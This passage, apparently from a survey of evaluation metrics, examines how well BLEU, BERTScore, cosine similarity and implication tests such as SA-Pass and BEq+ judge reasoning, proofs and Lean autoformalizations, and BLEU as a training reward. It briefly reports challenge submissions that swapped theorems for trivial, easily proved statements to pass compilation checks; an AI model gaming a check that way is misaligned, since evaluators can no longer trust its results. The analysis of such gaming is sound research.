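People who write test cases tend to produce the top right and bottom left cells. The balanced test uses all four cells, and compares same-meaning and opposite-meaning rewrites only where their word overlap is similar. The two tasks were deciding whether two hypotheses are distinct and deciding whether a constraint survives rewriting. Each task had 10 originals and 40 rewrites. Frias ran both tasks on nine configurations of seven embedding models.

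| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reversals with many shared words against restatements with few | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Same against opposite meaning at similar overlap, all nine configurations | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Reversals against paraphrases, both with an overlap of about 0.72, strongest two configurations | 0.79 to 0.90 |

When overlap isn't matched, every model appears to get almost every comparison wrong. With overlap matched, the two strongest models, bge and mxbai, usually gave the paraphrase a higher cosine similarity than the reversal. The drift guard's model scored near chance, at 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other. Because results depend so much on the embedding model, papers that report a "semantic similarity" score should name the model they used.

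*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a related result for models that match images with text. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its vector in a fairly consistent direction, so the vector contained the negation, but the similarity score between text and image reflected it poorly.

The balanced test is the right way to measure what embeddings can represent, but the unbalanced test may better predict how a check will perform. Real inputs are not balanced, and if most errors are short edits and most good rewrites are thorough, overlap in wording will raise the scores of the errors relative to those of the good rewrites. All nine configurations separated high-overlap from low-overlap rewrites with an AUROC of at least 0.975, so wording had a much stronger effect than meaning. The best cutoff also differed between high-overlap and low-overlap texts, typically by about 0.26 on the cosine scale,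 so a check with a single cutoff can't be optimal for both.

Frias tried three obvious repairs on the drift guard's two test sets. Switching to mxbai left the guard at or below chance on both. The other two repairs looked effective on the first set but fell close to chance (0.5) on the second. Combining cosine with the Jaccard index, to allow for overlap, scored 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the second. Replacing cosine with a natural language inference model gave an AUROC of 0.831 on the first and 0.533 on the second. A separate session had written the second set, and the relation between wording and meaning was different there.

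These results come from one author and a small sample. With 10 pairs in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for bge's best AUROC, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. A language model generated the texts, only one annotator labelled them, and Frias audited only one deployed system end to end. The texts are also short instructions about software and clinical trials, not proofs or worked solutions. In a long solution, one reversed word is a smaller part of the text and might lower the cosine even less. But an early mistake often changes the later steps too, which gives the metric more to detect. This may be why BERTScore with a reference did reasonably well on the grade-school problems in the ROSCOE experiments.

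*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an embedding model on natural language inference with medical texts. Classifying by cosine similarity was only 23.4% accurate, and many of the errors came from treating sentences with opposite meanings as similar. A language model fine-tuned for this kind of judgment reached 89.8%. The comparison puts the embedding model at a disadvantage, since no range of similarity values naturally corresponds to "contradiction". An older model trained for natural language inference reached only 27.0%, perhaps because it couldn't process long texts whole.

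### HOLogicBench: similar scores for different derivations

Evidence on full reasoning chains is scarcer. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared BERTScore with a score for matching individual steps in *HOLogicBench*. Their 1,379 problems involve rules about other rules in law and finance. For example, a problem might ask which travel policy covers an employee and whether an exception in a contract overrides it. They verified the answers with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs.

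The benchmark also deals with the usual complaint that a reference shows only one of many valid solutions. For each problem, an algorithm lists every derivation that uses only a fixed set of permitted inferences and has no unnecessary steps, which gives 192 references on average. A model's BERTScore is its highest score against any of them.

For the step-matching score, Wu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, match the candidate's steps with those of up to three of the closest references. Precision is the share of the candidate's steps that match the reference, and coverage is the share of the reference's steps that the candidate correctly carries out. The score is the F1 of the two for the best of these references. Wu and colleagues also measured how many critical steps, those common to all of a problem's references, each model got right.

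On 500 problems, the BERTScores of five models ranged only from 75.54% to 76.06%, while their step-matching F1 scores ranged from 22.64% to 27.82%. The table gives each model's results on those problems and its BERTScore on the whole benchmark.

| Model | Correct answers | Step-matching F1 | Critical steps correct | BERTScore, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, thinking mode | 69.00% | 27.82% | 27.41% | 74.81% |
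| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.00% | 24.72% | 23.33% | 73.72% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 62.40% | 23.89% | 23.14% | 73.89% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 58.20% | 22.89% | 20.52% | 73.25% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 67.00% | 22.64% | 17.72% | 73.54% |

BERTScore's raw values always fall in a narrow band, so a narrow range doesn't prove that they contain no information. Its ranking of the five models on the whole benchmark agrees with the step-matching ranking on 8 of the 10 pairs, for a Kendall's tau of 0.60. This is mild evidence in favour of using BERTScore to rank systems, though five models are too few to establish much.

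The results are less favourable across all 16 configurations on the full benchmark, where the Spearman correlation between BERTScore and answer accuracy is only about 0.35. Wu and colleagues also computed a ROSCOE-style score, the average similarity between each step of the candidate and its closest step in a reference. GPT-5.4-Mini had the highest ROSCOE-style score of the 16 but the lowest BERTScore. GLM-5.3-Flash, which answered the most questions correctly, tied for the lowest ROSCOE-style score. Two metrics intended to measure semantic similarity to the same references can thus rank the same model at opposite extremes.

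The step-matching score also has weaknesses. It depends on one judge model, which was given the reasoning but not the original problem, and Wu and colleagues do not report how well its matches agree with human ones. The references are also very different from normal explanations, averaging 6,837 tokens of template-generated text, while the models' outputs average 445. A model that leaves out routine steps gets low coverage even if its reasoning is sound, and the difference in length and style probably makes all the BERTScores more similar.

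### Cosine similarity to the correct answer

A less demanding method is to compare the reasoning with the correct answer alone. As a chain heads towards the right answer, its vector might move closer to the answer's vector. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, tested this on solutions to MATH problems by Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from Alibaba. After each step, Guo averaged the token vectors of the problem and the chain so far, then computed the cosine similarity between this average and the average vector of the correct answer.

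The similarity generally rose as the reasoning went on, but the curves for correct and incorrect chains were hard to tell apart. Guo shows this only in a plot, without an AUROC or similar statistic. This is also a much harder test than comparison with a worked solution, because the correct answer may be only a number, such as 1/11, with no reasoning to compare.

A different measure worked better on the same problems. Guo ran each chain through another model, Qwen3-8B, and calculated at each step how uncertain the model was about the tokens of the answer. This uncertainty consistently fell over the course of correct chains, while in incorrect chains it often stayed flat or rose, especially in the harder subjects. The calculation uses the correct answer, so it can't directly grade solutions to problems whose answer nobody knows.

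### Where cosine works: recognizing a shared approach

Cosine works better for detecting whether two solutions use the same method. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, needed such a measure to train a model to keep trying different methods. They took 60 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 64 model-written solutions each. For each question, they sampled pairs of solutions from the thirds with the highest and lowest cosine similarity. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, then judged whether the two solutions in each pair took the same mathematical approach.

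The judge agreed with the cosine ranking on 83.9% of pairs. It found the same approach in 77.2% of the high-similarity pairs and different approaches in 90.6% of the low-similarity pairs. Agreement was 92.2% for solutions of more than 6,000 tokens and 75.0% for those under 3,000, so the vectors of long texts apparently did not blur together as one might have expected.

Solutions with the same approach also tend to share words, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether rewording alone would make a solution look new. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 reword 300 solutions while keeping every step. The average cosine similarity between a reworded solution and its original was 0.834, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same question. This is good evidence that the embedding responds to more than exact wording, though the reworded solutions probably kept many of the same numbers and formulas.

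The 83.9% figure would probably be lower for pairs chosen at random, because the sample left out the middle third, where similarity is hardest to interpret. The judge was also a model, not a mathematician. Most importantly, two solutions can take the same approach even when only one is correct. Zhou and colleagues note that a solution that follows the correct path but fails on a minor step will still be very similar to the correct ones.

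Their training method therefore judges correctness by vote, treating the most common final answer among a model's attempts as correct. It uses cosine only to give a higher reward to more unusual solutions within each group, those that match the vote and those that don't. With a 4-billion-parameter model trained on one set of problems, this raised the share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 27.0% to 43.2%. When Zhou and colleagues made the reward for novelty large enough to outweigh the vote, single-attempt accuracy on MATH problems fell from 79.8% to 36.4%.

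### Logical embeddings

Some researchers have tried to change the embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes embedding models on negated and hedged sentences written by a language model. In *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, Heldring and Torres (2026) go further and propose computing similarity from an argument's premises and conclusion instead of its wording.

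Their similarity measure has two parts. The first is the Jaccard index of the two sets of premises, where two premises count as the same if each implies the other. The second is the Jaccard index of the logical consequences of the two conclusions. A weight σ between 0 and 1 combines them:

similarity = σ × (premise overlap) + (1 − σ) × (conclusion overlap)

In one of their examples, an argument with three premises concludes that Susan is the shortest sibling. A second argument has five premises, three of them equivalent to those of the first, and concludes that Susan is the shortest sibling and the only one with blond hair. The premise overlap is 3/5. The first conclusion, r, has only itself as a relevant consequence, while the second, "r and s", has four: r, s, "r or s" and "r and s". Only r is shared, so the conclusion overlap is 1/4. With σ = 0.5, the similarity is 0.425.

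This method is attractive because it puts the Rex arguments in the right order, which none of the overlap metrics did. It works with whole statements joined by words like "and" and "if", so let the first premise be "if Rex is a dog, Rex is a mammal". The proof by contradiction has the same premises and conclusion as the reference, so it scores 1. The fallacy and the reference have three distinct premises between them but share only one, and their conclusions differ. If premises and conclusion are weighted equally, the fallacy scores 1/6.

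The measure still doesn't test validity. Heldring and Torres define an argument as a set of premises from which the conclusion follows, so applying the formula to a fallacy goes beyond their definition. The measure also leaves out everything between the premises and the conclusion. This is a serious gap for grading reasoning chains, because a solution that starts from the right premises and reaches the right conclusion through a false step would get a perfect score.

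Heldring and Torres prove that two arguments get the same logical embedding only if their premises and conclusions are logically equivalent. Applying the method to ordinary text requires approximations. A language model extracts the premises and conclusion, and a model then checks whether the statements imply each other. This check can be lenient. In one example, it counted "forcing vaccination violates personal convictions" as equivalent to a premise that respecting bodily autonomy is fundamental to personal freedom. The version Heldring and Torres mainly tested also compares each pair of arguments separately, so it loses one of the mathematical properties the embedding depends on.

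Heldring and Torres tested logical embeddings by using them to sort 1,137 short arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies into two classes, apparently for and against. Logical embeddings scored higher than a small OpenAI embedding model with all five standard classifiers, with F1 scores from 0.842 to 0.884 compared with 0.780 to 0.872. A second version, which keeps the mathematical guarantee, scored lower than the OpenAI model with two of the five. The main results may also be slightly too high, because Heldring and Torres chose the number of dimensions that gave the highest F1, apparently on the test arguments themselves. Sorting arguments by side is much easier than finding a bad inference, and they did not test whether logical embeddings can be used to distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

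## Proofs and formal theorem statements: ranking systems against judging single texts

Mathematics is a good place to test overlap metrics because correctness is better defined for a proof than for an explanation of a photograph, and a program can check a proof written in a formal language. Some of the best results in favour of these metrics also come from mathematics. In two studies, overlap scores ranked systems much as experts did. But such rankings depend only on average scores, and in the study that also checked single texts, overlap scores were poor at identifying which texts were correct.

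### NaturalProver: a correlation of 0.93 from four systems

In *NATURALPROVER*, Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The training proofs came from ProofWiki, a website where volunteers write proofs that cite other theorems and definitions by title. Four systems then wrote proofs for new theorems. The first received only the theorem, and the second also received 20 titles picked by a search model. The third received the theorem and the titles that its reference proof cites. The fourth received the same input as the third and used a search procedure that favoured proofs mentioning those titles.

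Welleck and colleagues had fifteen mathematics students grade each proof step by step and then as a whole, from 0 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. They measured overlap with GLEU, which counts n-grams shared with the reference proof and can score a single text. On theorems from the validation set, GLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with correctness and 0.90 with usefulness, meaning whether the proof would help someone trying to prove the theorem. They concluded that optimizing for such metrics may be viable, though it would not guarantee the finer aspects of reasoning.

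For one of those aspects, symbolic errors such as using an undefined symbol, the correlation was −0.72. Because the sign of the error rates was reversed so that a positive correlation is always good, this means systems with more overlap tended to make more of these errors.

Each of these correlations comes from only four points, one per system. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely with four points. A correlation at least as strong as 0.93, in either direction, would then occur by chance 7% of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.72 would occur 28% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for the 0.93 runs from about −0.29 to almost 1.

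The results on the separate test set show how unstable such figures are:

| What the system saw | GLEU | Correct proofs | Steps with symbolic errors | Steps with language errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem only | 24.40 | 13% | 5.24% | 5.61% |
| Titles from a search model | 26.58 | 24% | 6.19% | 4.54% |
| Titles from the reference proof | 35.27 | 24% | 5.35% | 8.41% |
| The same titles, with a search favouring them | 34.49 | 32% | 3.65% | 5.58% |

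GLEU's correlation with correctness in this table is 0.76. Its correlation with symbolic errors has changed sign and is now 0.55, while its correlation with language errors, such as incomplete sentences, drops from 0.99 on the validation set to −0.66 here. GLEU also ranks the best system second, and its scores for the two systems with 24% correct proofs differ by almost nine points.

Those two systems differ in where their titles came from. Titles from the reference proof raise overlap directly, because the reference contains them, and they probably also help the model find a proof. Some of the correlation may therefore come from giving systems part of the reference. Still, the four points show that GLEU wasn't badly misleading when systems differed a lot, since the weakest system had the lowest score in the table.

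Welleck and colleagues don't report how well GLEU separates correct proofs from incorrect ones, but their examples suggest problems. In one, the model's proof and the reference both begin "By definition of geometric mean". The reference then gives the square root of ab, while the model gives (a² + b²)/2, which is wrong. In another, the model correctly proves that an even integer plus 5 is odd. Its proof differs substantially from the ProofWiki proof, which contains an error.

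### ShadowBench: 43 correct statements out of 242

The second study concerns formal statements. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether a proof written in its own language establishes a given statement. It can't check whether that statement means the same as the theorem in the textbook. A model that translates a theorem into Lean can therefore produce a valid proof of a different statement.

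In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models 178 theorems at postgraduate to research level to translate into Lean and prove. Two mathematicians then judged outputs from six systems: Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3-235B, and Codex running GPT-5.4, each with and without Numina-Lean-Agent, a set of search and compilation tools. They judged only the outputs that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted both the statement and its proof. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

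| System | Compiled | Correct | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with Numina | 99 | 19 | 13.5 |
| Opus 4.6 with Numina | 84 | 18 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-235B with Numina | 12 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 4.7 |

Han and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between BLEU's ranking of the six systems and the experts' ranking. The averages in the table give 0.93, so they may have aggregated the scores slightly differently. BLEU did better than both BEq+ (0.76), which tests whether two formal statements are logically equivalent, and a panel of three language models (0.72).

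This is a success for BLEU, but the systems were easy to rank. Two systems each produced 18 or 19 correct statements and the other four each produced between zero and four, so a metric that can tell these two groups apart gets most of the order right. The share of outputs that compiled had a correlation of 0.99 with the experts' ranking, even though only 43 of the 242 compiled outputs (17.8%) were correct.

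The results change when each metric has to accept or reject single outputs instead of ranking systems. BLEU needs a cutoff to do this, and Han and colleagues chose 0.1, the value that favours BLEU most on average. SA-Pass is their own test.

| Rule | Correct outputs accepted (of 43) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 199) | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever compiles | 43 | 199 | 17.8% |
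| BLEU above 0.1 | 29 | 95 | 55.0% |
| Panel of language models | 4 | 13 | 78.5% |
| BEq+ | 8 | 12 | 80.6% |
| SA-Pass | 40 | 0 | 98.8% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 82.2% |

Agreement rates of 55.0% for BLEU and 80.6% for BEq+ make BLEU look worse than it is. Most outputs were wrong, so agreement favours any rule that rejects a lot, and rejecting everything would beat both. A better measure is how much more often a rule accepts a correct output than a wrong one. BLEU accepted 67% of the correct outputs and 48% of the wrong ones, while BEq+ accepted 19% and 6%. Both carry some information, but neither is good enough to decide whether a particular translation is right, and only SA-Pass comes close.

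### How the implication test works

SA-Pass checks what a statement implies, so its wording matters much less. The preparation happens once per theorem. Mathematicians settle on a formal statement T of the intended theorem, and a language model proposes a set of smaller theorems S₁ to Sₙ, called shadows. Lean then has to confirm that T implies each shadow and that all the shadows together imply T:

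T ⇒ Sᵢ for every i, and S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ⇒ T

If a set fails, an expert guides the model in revising it. The first draft was good enough for 85% of the theorems, and preparing the checks took an average of about ten minutes per theorem.

A generated statement G then passes if three things hold. It compiles together with its proof, it implies every shadow, and the shadows together imply it:

G ⇒ Sᵢ for every i, and S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ⇒ G

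The conclusion of one theorem is that the derivatives of a function of x and z are both zero at a saddle point. The two shadows are the two halves of this conclusion, one for each derivative. A translation that mentions only x fails because it doesn't imply the shadow about z. A translation that adds an assumption, such as that the function is a polynomial, fails because it no longer covers every case. A translation that makes an extra claim, such as that the function is constant, implies both shadows but fails because it doesn't follow from them.

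Many wrong translations are harder to spot. Brahmagupta's formula gives the area of a quadrilateral whose corners lie on a circle. Claude Opus 4.8 with Numina wrote a statement that ends in the right formula but assumes that K equals a certain sum of two triangle areas, instead of defining K as the area of the quadrilateral. The proof therefore establishes only an identity about the number K. Lean accepted the proof, but SA-Pass rejected the statement.

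The three correct outputs that SA-Pass missed either named their supporting definitions differently from the reference or left them out. Han and colleagues use rewriting rules and a language model to match such names, but this failed in all three cases. The test also depends on T being correct, and Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after finding an error in its reference statement. The 98.8% figure comes from the test's own designers, and their sample included only 43 correct outputs, so an independent trial would be valuable.

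### Comparing with one fixed formulation

BEq+ also checks implications in both directions, but it compares the generated statement with a single reference statement. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues designed it to run without a language model (*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, 2024). It takes one statement as given and tries to derive the other with a fixed list of proof methods. First it looks for a direct proof from the given statement. If that fails, it matches the two conclusions and tries to derive the assumptions of one from those of the other. A third method proves the given statement's conclusion as an intermediate result and continues from there. BEq+ then repeats this in the other direction and accepts the pair only if both directions succeed.

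A correct statement can fail this test because there are many ways to formalize a theorem. Two equivalent translations may use different library definitions or arrange their assumptions differently, and BEq+ rejects the pair if proving their equivalence needs a step that isn't on the list. On 3,752 pairs that people had labelled, 98.0% of the pairs BEq+ accepted were equivalent, but it accepted only 48.3% of the equivalent pairs.

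Logically, SA-Pass and BEq+ test the same thing, because the shadows together are equivalent to T. SA-Pass is more practical because its small checks are easier to prove, and Han and colleagues wrote them in several variants to allow for differences in notation. BEq+ compares only the final statements, so it can also miss a false supporting definition. In one case, two Claude models defined a "projective" map as a "proper" one, which is a weaker property, and then proved the theorem that projective maps are proper.

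A more powerful prover would reject fewer correct statements, but it would also accept more incorrect ones. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, point out that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean. Its library proves both, so each implies the other even though they are unrelated. When they let GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs and required only that the proofs compile, it proved both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 pairs that were not equivalent in meaning. BEq+ accepted 54 of 100 such pairs. They had assembled these pairs to be difficult and included all ten that BEq+ was already known to get wrong, so the rate on ordinary pairs is much lower.

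This affects SA-Pass as well. The intended theorems are true and a generated statement must come with a proof, so the intended and generated statements are always logically equivalent. The test is informative only because its proofs are short and have to use the generated theorem. SA-Pass accepted none of the 199 wrong outputs, which is evidence that these restrictions are enough.

Human labels can be wrong too. Li and colleagues reviewed 471 pairs labelled equivalent in the data of Poiroux and colleagues, and changed 102 labels. Their own programs' failure to certify the pairs prompted most of these changes, which may bias the new labels in the programs' favour. They also judged whether each statement was equivalent to the reference, which is a stricter test than the original one of whether it was faithful to the informal theorem.

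### How a metric can rank systems well and still misjudge texts

Averages can hide errors completely. Suppose three systems each translate four theorems, and an overlap metric gives these scores:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | 0.10, correct | 0.30, correct | 0.60, correct |
| Theorem 2 | 0.40, wrong | 0.30, correct | 0.30, correct |
| Theorem 3 | 0.50, wrong | 0.50, wrong | 0.40, correct |
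| Theorem 4 | 0.20, wrong | 0.70, wrong | 0.90, wrong |
| Average score | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Correct | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The metric ranks the systems perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 1. But within each system, every wrong translation scores higher than every correct one. Across systems, the wrong translations of theorems 2 and 3 also outscore the correct ones. Someone who used the metric to choose between a correct and a wrong translation, from the same system or of the same theorem, would choose wrongly every time. The metric could still rank the systems correctly if better systems also write more like the references, for reasons unrelated to correctness.

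Real metrics are rarely this perverse. More often, they have a weak signal that averaging makes stronger. Say a metric accepts a share s of correct texts and a share f of wrong ones. If a share a of a system's texts is correct, the share m that the metric accepts is

m = s × a + f × (1 − a) = f + (s − f) × a

If s is larger than f and both are the same for every system, m rises with a. With enough texts, even a metric slightly better than chance will then rank the systems correctly.

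In ShadowBench, BLEU accepted about 67% of correct texts (s) and 48% of wrong ones (f), so it would shrink a true gap of 10 percentage points between two systems to about 2. For systems that get about half of their texts right, a perfect metric needs about 200 texts per system for a 10-point gap to be twice its standard error, while BLEU would need about 5,000. Adding texts doesn't make BLEU better at judging a single text, because it would still accept almost half of the wrong ones.

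This reasoning also explains why Poiroux and colleagues defend BEq+ despite its many misses. They argue that agreement on single pairs doesn't capture how a metric behaves on a whole benchmark. Across 65 combinations of models and methods, BEq+ had a Kendall's tau of 0.872 with human-judged accuracy. It accepts hardly any wrong statements, so if it misses roughly half of the correct ones for every system, the systems stay in the same order. However, it understates accuracy. One improvement to GPT-4o's translations raised their human-judged accuracy from 31.0% to 45.1%, while BEq+ showed a rise from 18.5% to 23.4%.

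The argument is sound, but it depends on s and f being similar for all systems. In ShadowBench, BLEU accepted 6 of the 8 wrong outputs from Opus 4.6 without Numina, but only 9 of the 26 from GPT-5.4 without Numina. These samples are small, but they give no reason to assume equal rates. A system that imitates the references' style will tend to have a higher f, so it will look better than it is.

BLEU's ranking does become unreliable when different kinds of systems are added. Han and colleagues also ran 19 models and model pairs without an agent program such as Claude Code or Codex. None produced an output that passed SA-Pass, yet eight had a higher average BLEU than GPT-5.4 with Numina, which the experts ranked first. Opus 4.6 on its own had the highest BLEU of all, 18.9. Some of these models may have translated theorems correctly and failed only at the proof, since very few of their outputs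 compiled. Still, a developer who chose a system for the whole task by its BLEU score would have picked one that never completed it.

A metric can also lose its value once people compete on a task. An early version of ShadowBench was part of a public challenge with 27 teams. Across those teams, the share of outputs that compiled had a rank correlation of only 0.41 with a version of SA-Pass that gives partial credit, and no team was in the top five on both measures. Many low-scoring submissions had replaced the theorem with a trivial, easily proved statement. The partial-credit score is a less reliable standard than expert judgment, since it correlated at 0.82 with the experts in the six-system comparison, but that is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 0.99 to 0.41.

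### BLEU alongside compilation checks

According to Poiroux and colleagues, Azerbayev and colleagues found as early as 2023 that BLEU correlated weakly with the accuracy of translations into formal statements in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises.

Zhang, Quan and Freitas (2024), in *Consistent Autoformalization for Constructing Mathematical Libraries*, still recommend BLEU if it is reported with the share of outputs that are free of syntax errors. The two measures catch different failures. A trivial statement has no syntax errors but shares little with the reference, while a near copy with a misplaced symbol has high overlap but fails the syntax check. In their experiments with the proof assistant Isabelle, 40.5% of GPT-3.5's translations were free of syntax errors with no examples, and 38.7% with three. BLEU, using only single words and word pairs, rose from 2.15 to 14.23, a difference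 that the syntax check alone would have missed.

But they did not show that the translations with higher BLEU were more accurate. Their evidence is that automatic metrics correlate with each other, because they considered expert grading too expensive and too subjective for this task. Two metrics can correlate because both are affected by the same irrelevant feature, such as whether the output contains extra commentary.

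ShadowBench in effect tests the combination of compilation and BLEU on single texts, since every output that the experts judged had already compiled. They found 17.8% of these outputs correct. Also requiring a BLEU score above 0.1 would raise that share only to 23.4% and would discard 14 of the 43 correct outputs.

Poiroux and colleagues used BLEU without a reference. They had a model write 50 translations of each theorem, discarded those that Lean rejected as badly formed, and kept the one that overlapped most with the others. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 31.0% to 45.1%. Most of the gain probably came from Lean's check. Choosing by overlap without the check was hardly better than taking the model's single most probable output, while even a random choice among the translations that passed was a substantial improvement.

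## BLEU and BERTScore as training rewards

A score that can pick the best of several candidates can also be used to train the model that writes them. Machine translation researchers were already using BLEU this way in 2016, according to *RIVAL* (2025), but Chang and colleagues report that such attempts had unstable training and produced worse text. Their method, BLEUBERI, avoided both problems and is the best recent evidence in favour of an overlap metric. But it trains models to handle general chat requests, and the same experiments give little reason to use BLEU on reasoning.

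### Why BLEU agrees with chat users

BLEUBERI grew out of a comparison with 889 user votes from a public chat site. BLEU with five references agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, which need no references, did slightly better. The one with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%. For the one with 27 billion, Chang and colleagues report 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% in their results, so BLEU trailed it by either 12 votes or 30. Both gaps are small for a metric that only counts shared words. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score did better than either alone, which suggests that they measure different things.

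Agreement depends heavily on which model writes the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement. References from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer answer (65.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's references reached only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long.

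One of the requests shows why BLEU can work as a training reward. A user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer that had headings for both languages and the figure 6.1 got a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other got 0.10. A good answer to such a request has to contain certain names, numbers and headings, and strong models nearly always include them. Requests on a chat site are also varied, so many bad answers have obvious faults, such as ignoring the requested format.

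### How the training loop works

BLEUBERI uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, and a program computes each answer's BLEU score against the reference. Answer i, with score rᵢ, then gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average of the eight scores and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

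Suppose four answers to the same prompt have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. The average is 0.20 and σ is about 0.07, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0.010, 0.020, 0.020 and 0.030 would give the same advantages. Only the differences between answers to the same prompt matter, and dividing by σ removes the overall scale of those differences.

A reward therefore needs good item-level agreement when comparing answers to the same problem. A metric that ranks whole systems well may still lack this, as BLEU did on the Lean translations. If the two Rex candidates were the only two in a group, the fallacy would get an advantage of +1 and the valid proof −1.

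Chang and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts from a pool of 50,000, most of them writing tasks. They picked the prompts on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. In a trial with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 across benchmarks after training on the hardest prompts, but only 33.4 after training on easy ones, slightly less than before any training.

### What the training achieved

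The next table gives averages over four benchmarks of general requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The reward model is the one with 8 billion parameters. Imitation means training the model to reproduce the references word by word.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
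| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as the BLEU training | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward improved it almost as much as training it with the reward model. Random rewards hardly helped, so the gain was not a side effect of the training procedure. The reward model had a clearer lead on the smaller Qwen model, while BLEU was slightly ahead on Llama.

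The last row weakens the case somewhat. With the same number of training steps, plain imitation of the references did about as well as the BLEU reward on two of the models and clearly better on Qwen2.5-3B. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is entirely fair, since imitation took about nine passes through the data to match the step count. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from having good references, and BLEU is one workable way to use them.

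Bad references remove the benefit. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it averaged 34.6, almost no gain. With Claude's references, it averaged 42.4. Gemini was the stronger chat model on the leaderboard they cite, but its references averaged about 670 tokens, and Qwen could write at most 512 during training. The brevity penalty may therefore have outweighed the rest of the score.

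Two annotators also compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU version's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. If the second annotator called more than six pairs a tie, they preferred the reward-model version more often than the BLEU version. Both annotators co-wrote the study, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the comparison supports at most the claim that the two versions are roughly as good as each other.

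BLEU training did not make the answers less factual. A program that extracts claims and checks them against web searches scored the BLEU version at 89.0 on one set of questions, compared with 87.0 for the reward-model version. The scores were 54.2 and 50.5 on a second set, and 60.5 and 60.7 on a third. The program checks only whether the claims have support, so an answer can score well without answering the question.

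### Mathematics and reasoning

Chang and colleagues repeated the agreement test on 18,219 chats to see where BLEU works, using one reference from Claude for each chat. A small Llama model sorted the chats into six domains. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where 662 of the 3,028 prompts were classification tasks. They report the rates for each domain only in a chart and did not test whether five references would have narrowed the gap between BLEU and the reward models.

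They suggest two causes. One is that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may handle equations badly, which better software could fix. The other is that equivalent solutions can use different words and symbols, which no tokenizer can fix. Extra reference solutions could cover the few standard methods for a quadratic equation, but hardly every approach to an olympiad problem.

How users vote probably matters too. In most chats, users favor relevance, completeness and format, which word overlap tracks fairly well. In mathematics chats, their votes are more likely to depend on whether the result is right, which one number can determine.

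Chang and colleagues also tried making the model reason before it answered. They instructed it to put its reasoning and final answer in separately marked sections, and rewarded it for doing so. After training on the 1,000 hardest prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 without forced reasoning and 38.6 with it. On the harder version of one benchmark, ArenaHard, its score fell from 13.3 to 2.7.

BLEU scored only the final answers in this experiment, and the reasoning was not compared with any reference, so the result does not show that BLEU fails at grading reasoning. The benchmarks were the same general ones as before, and earlier research had found that explicit reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. The two runs also differed in their length limit and batch size. The experiment does show that BLEUBERI's success on chat requests did not extend to a model that had to reason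 first.

### Rewarding overlap with a reference chain

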